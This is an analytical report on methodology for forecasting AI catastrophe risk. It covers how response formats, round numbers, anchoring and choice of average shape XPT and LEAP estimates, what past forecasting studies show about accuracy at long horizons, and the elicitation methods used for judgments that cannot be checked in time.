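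Rounding to whole percentages matters for the risk curve because most AI estimates are below 1% for 2030 and above it for 2100. There are a hundred whole percentages from 1% to 100%, but only zero is below 1%. Suppose somebody believes the risk is 0.02% by 2030 and 3% by 2100, a 150-fold rise, but doesn't think of using decimals. They can still enter 3% for 2100, but for 2030 they have to choose between 1%, which makes the rise threefold, and 0%, which makes it infinite.

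Many people avoid decimals. In a 2018 online survey, 395 Americans typed in the percentage chance that humans would go extinct within 50 years. About a third entered 0% and a fifth entered 1%, but only 5% gave an answer between the two. The XPT's public survey seems to show how this can change the shape of a forecast over time. The median probability of extinction from nuclear weapons was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For AI, the medians were 0.001%, 1% and 2%. The medians are identical from 2050 onward, but over the whole period the nuclear estimate doubles while the AI estimate rises 2,000-fold. Nearly all of that difference depends on whether the middle respondent expressed "very unlikely by 2030" as 1% or as something close to zero.

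The Institute's "1 in X" experiment covered only members of the public. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, since they have thought about these risks before, and their medians for AI extinction by 2030, 0.02% and 0.0001%, show that many of them use decimals. But the public's estimates shifted by almost six orders of magnitude, so even a much weaker effect would matter. If experts shifted by a tenth as much on a log scale, their estimates would still fall about fourfold, and the XPT experts' 3% for AI extinction by 2100 would become 0.8%. The ratio between the 2030 and 2100 figures would stay the same if both fell by the same factor, but the very small 2030 figure may well be more sensitive.

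### Round numbers and fifty-fifty

People also favour certain numbers within a scale. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP results, the expert medians for catastrophe under rapid AI progress are 1%, 5% and 10%. Under slow progress, the second and third medians are 1% and 2%. So many carefully reasoned estimates would be unlikely to land on the most familiar small percentages by chance.

If respondents use only 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and choose whichever is proportionally closest to their belief, then 1% can stand for anything from about 0.7% to 1.4%, and 10% for anything from about 7% to 14%. The tenfold rise in the rapid scenario could then reflect a believed rise of anywhere from fivefold to twentyfold. The finding that rapid progress makes a catastrophe exactly five times as likely by both 2050 and 2100 is similarly imprecise, because going from 1% to 5% and from 2% to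 10% are both natural moves for someone who thinks in round numbers.

Below 1%, the familiar numbers are proportionally further apart, because people tend to move by whole decimal places. A worried forecaster who goes up one familiar number at each date might answer 1%, 5% and 10%, a tenfold rise, while a skeptic doing the same might answer 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, a hundredfold rise. This could partly explain why the least worried XPT forecasters had the steepest curves. It can't be the main reason, because the superforecasters started even lower for natural catastrophes, at 0.0026% by 2030, but that estimate rose only nineteenfold.

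The most troublesome familiar number is 50%. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that people who answer 50% often mean "I don't know" rather than a one-in-two chance. Such answers affect means much more than medians. Imagine that 100 people all believe the risk is 1% at every date, but two of them give up and answer 50% for 2030, and fifteen do so for 2100. The mean rises from 2% to 8.4%, though nobody believes the later date is riskier, while the median stays at 1%.

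In the 2018 survey of Americans, the share of people who put the chance of extinction at 50% or more rose from 6% within 50 years to 13% within 100 years and 30% within 500 years. Respondents' median confidence in their answers fell from 80 to 65 to 57 on a 100-point scale. Some may have meant "I don't know", but the rise doesn't prove this, because extinction is more likely over 500 years than over 50.

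The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber found a more general version of the same habit. The less sure people are of their answer, the closer it tends to be to some default in the middle. Even a slight pull toward that default greatly distorts estimates of rare events. If an answer is 99% the forecaster's own belief and 1% a default of fifty-fifty, someone who believes the risk is zero will answer 0.5%, which is more than the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100.

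So a pull toward fifty-fifty of less than 1% could in principle have produced the superforecasters' entire long-range estimate. But their median for 2030 was one in a million, which allows a pull of at most two in a million. To explain both estimates, the pull would have to be thousands of times stronger for 2100 than for 2030. People are less sure about 2100, but it seems unlikely that this would make the pull so much stronger. The same superforecasters also put natural catastrophe by 2100 at only 0.05%, so they could give very low numbers for distant dates, at least for dangers with a long historical record.

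An expert with no idea may default to a number other than 50%. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, such an expert might split the 100 percentage points evenly and give each of the five levels of harm 20. If an expert believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance but moves a quarter of the way toward an even split, their answer will be 5.75%. This may help to explain why the average estimate for catastrophe was above 5% for all 24 risks, even with precautions. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies. Splitting the lowest level of harm into two could test for this effect. Experts with firm beliefs would give catastrophe the same probability as before, while those drifting toward an even split would give it a lower one.

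### Earlier estimates as anchors

The background material given to XPT participants for the AI questions listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results. Four of them were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. Critics of the tournament have argued that these numbers acted as anchors, or starting points that people don't move far enough away from. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, close to the 5% that appeared most often in the list. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had treated the listed 10% as the pessimists' position and hadn't wanted to go above it.

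Anchors of this kind could make the curve steeper. Published estimates of AI risk usually look many decades ahead or give no date, so participants had many numbers to draw on for 2100 and few for 2030. Without seeing the list, an expert might say 0.02% by 2030 and 1% by 2100, a 50-fold rise. If seeing the list moved the second answer halfway to 5%, the expert would say 3%, and the rise would be 150-fold. The XPT experts' actual medians were 0.02% and 3%.

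The main difficulty for this argument is that the superforecasters saw the same list and gave 0.38%, less than a tenth of its most common figure. Perhaps they are better at resisting anchors, or noticed that many of the estimates came from the same small community. Experts may also have known the estimates for years, in which case the list would have made little difference. And moving toward other informed people's forecasts isn't necessarily a bias, since those forecasts are some evidence. Every participant could see the list, so the tournament has no comparison group to show how much it mattered.

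### What the scatter of answers for 2030 does to averages

The XPT experts' answers for extinction by 2030 cover about ten orders of magnitude, compared with about three for most of their answers for 2100. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about what AI might do before 2030. But three people who all consider extinction by 2030 practically impossible might write 0.01%, one in a million and one in a billion, and their choice of number may be mostly a matter of taste. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes how people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero, but greatly overestimate them when asked to think about an unlikely event.

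When answers are this scattered, the steepness of the group's curve depends on which average the researcher chooses. The table shows five imaginary forecasters whose answers are spread roughly as widely as the XPT experts'. The geometric mean multiplies the five answers and takes the fifth root, so a tenfold change in a small answer shifts the mean by the same factor as a tenfold change in a large one.

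| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2100 | 2100 figure as a multiple of 2030 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000000001% | 0.1% | 100 million |
| B | 0.0001% | 1% | 10,000 |
| C | 0.02% | 3% | 150 |
| D | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| E | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| Median | 0.02% | 3% | 150 |
| Mean | 2.2% | 22.8% | 10 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0018% | 3.5% | 1,900 |

The same ten answers give a tenfold rise using the mean, a 150-fold rise using the median and a 1,900-fold rise using the geometric mean. The mean mostly reflects E, who is already very worried about 2030, and the geometric mean reflects A's many zeros. The median depends entirely on C. If C had written 0.002% for 2030, which would feel like much the same opinion, the median's multiple would have jumped to 1,500 while the mean's stayed at 10.

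The choice of average matters even for 2100, where the XPT answers are less scattered. Experts and superforecasters together gave 163 forecasts of AI-caused extinction by then, seven of which were exactly zero. Converted into yearly risks, the rest have a mean of 0.12%, a median of 0.013% and a geometric mean of 0.0055%, so the mean is 22 times the geometric mean. Reporting medians, as the XPT and LEAP do, is reasonable because a few extreme forecasts can't move a median far.

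### Showing several dates together

Participants in both the XPT and LEAP saw 2030, 2050 and 2100 side by side, and may have spaced out their answers simply because three nearly equal ones would look careless. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes something similar in a medical project, where experts on cancer of the oesophagus marked several probabilities on one line from 0 to 1 and seemed to spread out their marks to look pleasing. Those probabilities didn't involve dates, but three boxes in a row could easily encourage the same habit.

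Seeing the dates together could also bring a person's answers closer to each other. Someone who starts with 0.1% for 2030 may treat it as an anchor and give 1% for 2100, when they would have said 5% if asked only about 2100. Someone who starts with 2100 might give too high an answer for 2030. The order of the dates would then affect how steeply the estimates rise with the horizon.

Earlier questions can also affect later answers, which may partly explain why the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues put the automation of every occupation 69 years later than the arrival of machines that can do every task. People who were asked about occupations had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through these examples may have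 shifted people's expectations. If so, a survey that asks about particular obstacles to an AI catastrophe before asking for its probability might get lower estimates, especially for dates when people think the obstacles will still exist.

No published experiment has had one group of experts estimate the risk of AI catastrophe by 2030, another by 2050 and a third by 2100. The closest evidence is the Good Judgment Project's question about the Assad regime. Each forecaster saw only one of two periods, and only the superforecasters gave a clearly higher probability for the longer one. This suggests that if each person saw only one date, the public might give almost the same estimates for every date, but superforecasters would still give higher estimates for later ones.

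The 2018 survey of Americans could provide another clue, because it presented 50, 100 and 500 years in random order. Using only each person's first answer would give three groups of about 130 people, none of whom had yet seen another period. The published results don't include that comparison.

LEAP could run the experiment on experts. If about 280 took part, as in its second wave, the organisers could ask three groups of 70 about a different date each and a fourth group about all three. A much wider gap between the 2030 and 2100 answers in the fourth group would mean that asking about the dates together widens the gap. The 2030 answers vary too much for groups of that size to reveal small differences, but an effect nearly as large as that of the "1 in X" format on the public's answers would be easy to detect.

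## How forecast accuracy changes as the horizon lengthens

To find out whether long-range forecasts tend to be right, researchers have to compare old forecasts with what happened. If events usually happen less often than forecasters expected, and the gap grows with the horizon, then estimates of AI catastrophe by 2100 may be too high relative to those for 2030. Few old forecasts are good enough for this comparison, and the results depend on how researchers define "accurate".

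### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About a fifth of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 20% will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

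The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures discrimination alone. To draw one, a researcher picks a threshold, such as 30%, and treats every forecast at or above it as an alarm. The researcher then calculates what share of the events that happened had an alarm, and what share of those that didn't happen had one. Those two shares give one point on the curve, and other thresholds give the rest. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as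 half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose that two companies in a fixed group of ten lose money each year, though not always the same two. For next year, a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a loss to four companies that look shaky and 0% to the other six, and both companies that lose money are among the four. Half of the 50% forecasts and none of the 0% forecasts come true, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The 50% forecasts each have a Brier score of 0.25 and the others score zero, for an average of 0.10. Each loss-making company had a higher forecast than six of the eight profitable ones and tied with the other two, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.88.

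The forecaster knows much less about which companies will be shaky in ten years. They could give every company the base rate of 20%, which is how often the event happens in general. Or they could keep 50% for the four companies that are shaky today and 0% for the rest. We'll assume that only one of the two losses comes from those four. The calibration error in the table is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened.

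| Forecast | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| In ten years, 20% for every company | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| In ten years, same forecasts as for next year | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

Forecasting the base rate for every event removes all discrimination but keeps calibration perfect. Keeping the old forecasts retains a little discrimination but gives a worse Brier score, because they are too confident. A forecaster who can't predict distant events well can therefore still be well calibrated by giving those events probabilities closer to the base rate.

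Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* compares experts' forecasts for one or two years ahead with longer-range ones, mostly three to five years ahead, using data from Philip Tetlock's large 2005 study of political forecasts. The experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at short range and 13% at long range. Their calibration hardly changed. The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was about 15 percentage points at short range and 16 at long range.

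AI catastrophe has no base rate, so skeptics and worried experts rely on different precedents, which imply very different probabilities. Forecasters could therefore be suitably cautious about the details of 2100 and still be far from the truth.

### Forecasts on public websites

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 users of PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists forecast public and sometimes personal events. Only 3% of the forecasts were for events more than five years ahead.

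| Time between forecast and outcome | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| More than 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

Taken at face value, these scores mean that people forecast more accurately five years ahead than five months ahead. On Metaculus, however, longer-range forecasts were slightly worse, with a Brier score of 0.151 for forecasts made within a year of the outcome and about 0.17 for those made earlier. These figures cover 798 questions and use the site's community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

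Rethink Priorities thinks the PredictionBook result probably comes from differences between the questions. Suppose one question asks whether France will still be in the European Union in ten years, and another whether a bill will pass a divided parliament within a year. Forecasters put the chance that France stays at 90% at the start and 99% a month before the deadline. They put the chance that the bill passes at 50% at the start and 70% a month before the vote. If France stays and the bill passes, the ten-year forecast scores 0.01, while the three forecasts from the final year average 0.11. The long-range forecast looks far better, even though the forecasts for both questions improved over time. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and Rethink Priorities cites an earlier analysis that found signs of it on these sites.

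When experts answer survey questions about AI risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100 on the same day, the questions may differ in difficulty as well as horizon. Catastrophe by 2030 may be easy to forecast because nearly everyone gives it a very low probability. Good scores on that question wouldn't show that the same people can judge the risk by 2100.

The calibration results are more relevant to the risk curve. On both sites, events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap grew with the horizon. Even PredictionBook users with more than 100 forecasts overestimated how often events would happen when looking more than a year ahead. Most questions were about whether some particular thing would happen, and forecasters may have focused too much on how plausible it sounded and too little on how rarely such things happen. Charles Dillon, who wrote the analysis, says he is reluctant to go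 below 10% for a plausible event when there is a long time left for it to happen.

If AI experts share that reluctance, their estimates for 2100 are too high and the curve is too steep, but the website data can't show by how much. Dillon fitted a correction to half of the forecasts and tested it on the other half. For horizons over five years, it multiplied the forecast by 0.86 and subtracted 11 percentage points. Applied to the XPT experts' 12% for AI catastrophe by 2100, that gives an impossible −0.6%. The correction suits questions with answers spread between 0% and 100%, and Dillon warns against taking its details too seriously. His calibration charts also group all forecasts below 10%, so they can't show whether forecasts of 5% are more accurate than forecasts of 0.01%.

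Open Philanthropy looked to older forecasts for evidence on horizons beyond ten years but learned little from them. Many were too vague to check. A 1964 forecast said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast was. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Open Philanthropy also commissioned a new study of several hundred old forecasts, but its scoring had problems. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study counted it as 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

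The Good Judgment Project used precise questions and explicit probabilities, but most of its forecasts were made only one to six months ahead. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters had an AUC close to 0.5, which is the level expected from chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Open Philanthropy suggests that superforecasters' accuracy might decline fairly slowly beyond a year, but the data don't extend that far.

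### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 are the best available test of accuracy at longer horizons. Participants judged the same countries at 5, 10 and 25 years, so the mix of subjects doesn't change with the horizon. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues calculated the AUC for these forecasts in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. The table combines those results with the Brier scores from the original study. "Specialists" are the experts on nuclear proliferation, and "generalists" are the other participants.

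| Forecasts | AUC, 5 years | AUC, 25 years | Brier score, 5 years | Brier score, 10 years | Brier score, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear proliferation, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Border changes, all forecasters | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The specialists could tell future nuclear powers from other countries almost as well 25 years ahead as five years ahead. But forecasters lost a good part of their ability to tell which borders would change as the horizon lengthened, and experts on border disputes did no better than anyone else.

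All the Brier scores get worse with time, partly because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which makes the outcomes harder to guess. Tetlock and colleagues therefore compared the forecasters with a simple rule that always predicts the actual base rate for the period, which nobody could have known in advance. On proliferation, the specialists matched the rule's score of 0.02 at five years and beat it at 25 years, when their score was half the rule's 0.10. On borders, the rule scored 0.09 at five years and 0.17 at 25, and the forecasters' lead over it shrank from about a third to about an eighth.

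These results rest on very few events. Only one candidate, Pakistan, became a declared nuclear power within five years of a forecast, when it tested weapons in 1998. On the specialists' ROC curve, a 30% threshold would have caught 82% of proliferation events at five years, with false alarms for 4% of the non-events. The 82% means that nine of the eleven specialists gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance in 1997. The 25-year results depend on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Asking more people about the same three countries adds little evidence, because all their forecasts are scored against the same outcomes.

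Tetlock and colleagues report calibration only for all three horizons combined. It was good for both nuclear proliferation and borders, with a calibration error between 0.002 and 0.003, which corresponds to typical gaps of about five percentage points between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. They also combine the horizons when they count failed predictions. Of the forecasts above 50% for nuclear proliferation, 23% of the specialists' and 45% of the generalists' were wrong. For borders, the figures were 24% and 27%.

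False alarms grew with the forecast horizon. For countries that did not go nuclear, the specialists' average forecast rose from 3% at five years to 9% at 25, and the generalists' rose from 5% to 13%. Some of that rise was reasonable, since a country has more chances to build a bomb in 25 years than in five. The specialists also became more confident about the countries that did go nuclear, raising their average forecast from 58% to 72%.

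Comparing the average forecast with the base rate shows whether people erred in a consistent direction:

| Average forecast minus actual frequency | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | +2 points | 0 points | +6 points |
| Border changes | −3 points | −1 point | −3 points |

At 25 years, forecasters expected too much proliferation but too few border changes. If a longer horizon alone raised probability estimates, they should have overestimated both. The website forecasters' tendency to overestimate at long range is therefore not a general rule, and applying a standard correction to AI estimates could easily make them worse.

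Even the six-point overestimate for proliferation depends heavily on Iran, for which the average 25-year forecast was about 48%. If Iran had tested a bomb before both deadlines, the base rate would have risen from 12% to 17%, and the overestimate would have shrunk to about one point. Tetlock and colleagues treat this as a plausible alternative history because Iran came so close.

Nuclear proliferation specialists overestimated proliferation slightly less than generalists did, by four points instead of six at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the specialists to exaggerate, because their field matters more if nuclear weapons are spreading. The result is some evidence against the suspicion, sometimes held by skeptics of AI risk, that experts exaggerate the danger they study. However, proliferation specialists had watched countries start and abandon weapons programmes, whereas AI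 risk specialists have no past catastrophes to learn from.

### Causal regularity

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that weapons and borders differ because long-range forecasting works when the same causes regularly produce the same effects. Tetlock and colleagues found this explanation convincing. Expert knowledge then helps most if the pattern is regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone sees it. The long run can sometimes be easier to predict than the short run, as in Treisman's example of how economic development affects democracy.

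Nuclear proliferation follows a fairly regular pattern. A country needs the technology and money to build a bomb, and leaders who think the benefits outweigh the sanctions or attacks it might provoke. In 1997, one participant wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, that North Korea was five to ten years away, and that the United States and Israel would make it difficult for countries in the Middle East to get a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues think the answers to a handful of questions about each country might reproduce most of the specialists' forecasts. Borders change for many more reasons, and few people know the politics of Sudan, Ukraine and Quebec equally well.

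The generalists may have relied too much on one simple theory. Etel Solingen, another commentator on the study, suggested that they expected countries with dangerous neighbours to seek nuclear weapons. Their forecasts mostly fit that explanation. Over 25 years, generalists gave Taiwan a 7% chance and Saudi Arabia 14%, while specialists gave them 1% and 6%. The theory had some merit, but the specialists knew more about what holds countries back, such as sanctions and domestic politics.

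Parts of AI risk may be regular enough to forecast. Computing power and benchmark scores have followed trends for years, which helps predict when AI will reach a given capability. Predicting whether that capability leads to a catastrophe is much harder. Someone could write a checklist for AI like the one for nuclear weapons, covering whether a system has the means to kill on a vast scale, whether anyone or anything would use them, and whether defences would fail, but nobody has seen which answers come before a catastrophe. There are also many possible routes to one, and in this respect AI catastrophe looks more like border change than proliferation.

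AI could also disrupt the trends that forecasters rely on, for example by speeding up its own development. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the most accurate forecasters in their study may be especially vulnerable to sudden change because their forecasts came closest to assuming a steady risk. That assumption worked from 1997 to 2022 but would fail badly if the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe jumped in the 2030s.

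Causal regularity is a reasonable explanation, but Treisman applied it after the results were known. Two subjects and three new nuclear powers are too few to test it. Tetlock and colleagues propose a tournament running from 2024 to 2049, in which some generalists would get checklists. If the causal regularity explanation is right, the checklists should help more with nuclear proliferation than with borders.

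Tetlock and colleagues also extended their accuracy curves beyond 25 years. In their projection, after a little more than 50 years, border forecasts become no better than always saying 50%, which earns a Brier score of 0.25, while the proliferation specialists still do better than that after a century. The projection shouldn't carry much weight, because it assumes that Brier scores keep rising toward 1, the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong. A forecaster who moves to the base rate as their knowledge runs out will average no worse than 0.25, however distant the date.

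### The XPT's record so far

The XPT is a more direct test because its participants also forecast AI catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025, less than three years after the forecasts closed.

Participants badly underestimated AI progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute shows by comparing the outcomes with the probabilities people had given them:

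| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One outcome with a forecast of 2.3% could be bad luck, but all four forecasts missed in the same direction. The outcomes aren't independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

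Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they didn't simply underestimate all technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

The forecasters' mistake about AI probably made the XPT's risk curves too steep, because shorter timelines raise risk estimates for 2030 by a larger factor than those for 2100. If superforecasters had put the chance of dangerous AI by 2030 at 10% instead of 1%, the growing chance of its arrival could, by itself, have made their risk estimate for 2100 at most 10 times their estimate for 2030, instead of 100 times.

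Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant didn't beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing will change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

For AI catastrophe, the no-change method gives a probability of 0% for every date, so until a catastrophe happens it will score better than any forecaster who gives a higher probability. The nuclear proliferation forecasts suggest that such rules compare best with experts over short horizons. At five years, predicting no change was as accurate as the specialists, with a Brier score of 0.02 (lower is better). At 25 years, it scored 0.12 and the specialists scored 0.05. The XPT participants' failure to beat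 the no-change method over three years therefore doesn't mean that their judgment adds nothing over 30 years.

The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. So short-range accuracy does not yet show whose long-range estimates to trust, which the organisers had hoped to learn from it.

This is a weak test, though, because a participant's accuracy score depended on hydrogen prices and nuclear arsenals as well as AI, and skill at forecasting one may be a poor guide to skill at forecasting the others. The AI experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI outcomes, which is a reason to take their timelines more seriously but gives little support to their view of the danger once powerful AI arrives.

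Forecasts in a more recent survey were more accurate on AI benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed predictions that 421 people made about a year ahead of what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The forecasts for software engineering and general computer use were fairly close, but the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Respondents did worse on economic effects. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

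The shorter horizon may partly explain why the survey respondents did better than the XPT participants. But half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so the reason may instead be that they were more willing to expect rapid progress. Within the survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. The one-year record therefore did little to settle which group was right about the following decade, and someone who predicts benchmark scores correctly can still be wrong about how much those scores matter.

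### When errors grow in one direction

Economic forecasts can be checked against many more outcomes than political ones, and some show a clear bias that grows with the horizon. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with the actual results.

| Average over-optimism | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
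|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, as a share of GDP | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Economic growth, percentage points | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Errors normally get larger at longer horizons, but an unbiased forecaster's errors should still average out to about zero. In these forecasts, the average error also grew with the horizon. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. A finance ministry that forecasts strong growth can avoid cutting spending or raising taxes, and nobody can prove it wrong for years. The growth forecasts probably account for more than half of the error in the three-year budget forecasts, since each percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast worsened the budget balance by about half a percent of GDP.

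The length of the horizon can't fully explain the optimistic bias, because some countries avoided it. Chile, which protects its official forecasts from political pressure, was not over-optimistic, and Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic about their budgets. The bias was worse in euro countries, where a budget rule gave governments another reason to publish optimistic forecasts. Longer horizons seem to have given forecasters more freedom to publish forecasts that suited them.

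People who forecast AI risk have even more freedom to give the answer that suits them, since nobody will check their 2100 estimates for decades, but it isn't obvious which answer that is. An employee of an AI company might prefer a low number, while a researcher who raises money to study AI risk might prefer a high one. These opposing preferences would widen disagreement at long horizons more than they would move the median.

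Economists can also look for bias by tracking how forecasts for a given year change as that year approaches. If forecasters use all the information they have, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise their numbers. Frankel's averages suggest that governments typically cut a growth forecast by about 1.4 percentage points between three years ahead and one year ahead, so anyone who noticed the pattern could have improved on the official figures. However, not every country published forecasts at all three horizons.

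A steady fall in a panel's yearly estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe by 2050 wouldn't prove that the early estimates were too high. Suppose the risk really is 2%. In 98 of 100 possible futures there is no catastrophe, and a rational estimate gradually falls to zero by the end of 2050. In the other two, it jumps to 100%. The changes cancel out only when averaged over all hundred futures, and researchers will observe just one. A rise without any news would be more suspicious, because each year without a catastrophe should lower the remaining risk a little.

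### Scoring forecasts of something that has never happened

The same problem makes it hard to judge forecasts of nuclear war. No one used nuclear weapons in combat between 1997 and 2022. When Tetlock and colleagues scored the 10- and 25-year forecasts against that outcome, the proliferation specialists had an average Brier score of 0.01 and the generalists 0.06 (lower is better). The specialists scored better only because they had given lower probabilities. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the generalists would have scored better, with 0.73 to the specialists' 0.85.

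The absence of nuclear war also doesn't show how large the risk was. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the true yearly risk might have been 5%, or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear war, so the absence of one is only modest evidence against that estimate.

The XPT forecasts for AI catastrophe by 2030 are so low that we will learn even less about their accuracy from the outcome. The experts' estimate of 0.35% is 35 times the superforecasters' 0.01%, but the two will get nearly the same Brier score either way. If no catastrophe happens, both will score almost exactly zero, and if one does, both will score more than 0.99.

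Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for extreme risks because it heavily penalises forecasters who give tiny probabilities to things that happen. A forecaster's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If a catastrophe happened, the experts' penalty would be 5.7 and the superforecasters' 9.2. If it didn't, the penalties would be 0.0035 and 0.0001. Logarithmic scoring would therefore separate the two groups clearly only after a catastrophe, when their forecasts could no longer help prevent it.

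In other fields, forecasts of rare events can be tested across many similar cases. If a forecaster gave each of a thousand unrelated accidents a 0.35% chance and none happened, that would be good evidence of overestimation, because there would be only a 3% chance of seeing no accidents if the forecasts were right. AI risk forecasts can't be tested this way because we have only one civilisation to observe. Researchers could instead collect forecasts of many other rare disasters, but they would have to assume that people who judge dam failures well also judge AI well.

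AUC also can't show whether a risk estimate is the right size, because it measures only ranking. Dividing every forecast by a thousand would leave the AUC unchanged, so a forecaster could correctly rank AI as more dangerous than asteroids and supervolcanoes and still be wrong about its risk by a factor of a thousand.

Forecasts of smaller events are easier to score. The LEAP experts implicitly gave about a 15% chance that, by the end of 2031, AI will have caused an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Researchers will be able to check that forecast then, and they can check forecasts of AI capabilities every year. These results could show that a forecaster expects progress too late or accidents too often, and either error would affect the shape of the risk curve.

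Predicting a catastrophe from smaller events still takes judgment, and people who agree about the warning signs may disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. In the 1997 group, forecasts of how many countries would get nuclear weapons had almost no correlation with forecasts of nuclear war. People who expected a nuclear war tended to believe that deterrence is fragile, and even a perfect record of forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons would not have shown whether that belief was right.

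## Eliciting long-range judgments that cannot be checked in time

Anyone who makes a forecast for 2100 today is unlikely to live to see it scored. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts as a main weakness of forecasting in this field. Researchers in other fields face the same problem when they need estimates that data cannot supply, such as how much melting ice sheets will add to sea levels this century. They get these estimates from experts through formal procedures called expert elicitation. Each procedure substitutes something for the missing outcome, such as other experts' reasons, questions with known answers, other people's forecasts or events that will happen sooner.

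### Answering privately, then again

In a Delphi study, experts revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous ratings and reasons. Saeri and colleagues, who used the method for their 24 AI risks, expect anonymity to make people less likely to defer to the majority or to someone senior. They also expect written reasons to show when experts disagree only because they read the question differently, which the experts can then correct in another round.

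The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a newer version of Delphi. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used it to rank emerging issues in biotechnology. Participants privately scored each issue, discussed their thinking, and then privately scored it again, and the organisers combined the second scores mathematically. The group tried to agree on what the words meant but did not try to agree on the answer. According to *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, groups using the Sheffield Elicitation Framework instead discuss their differences until they reach a consensus.

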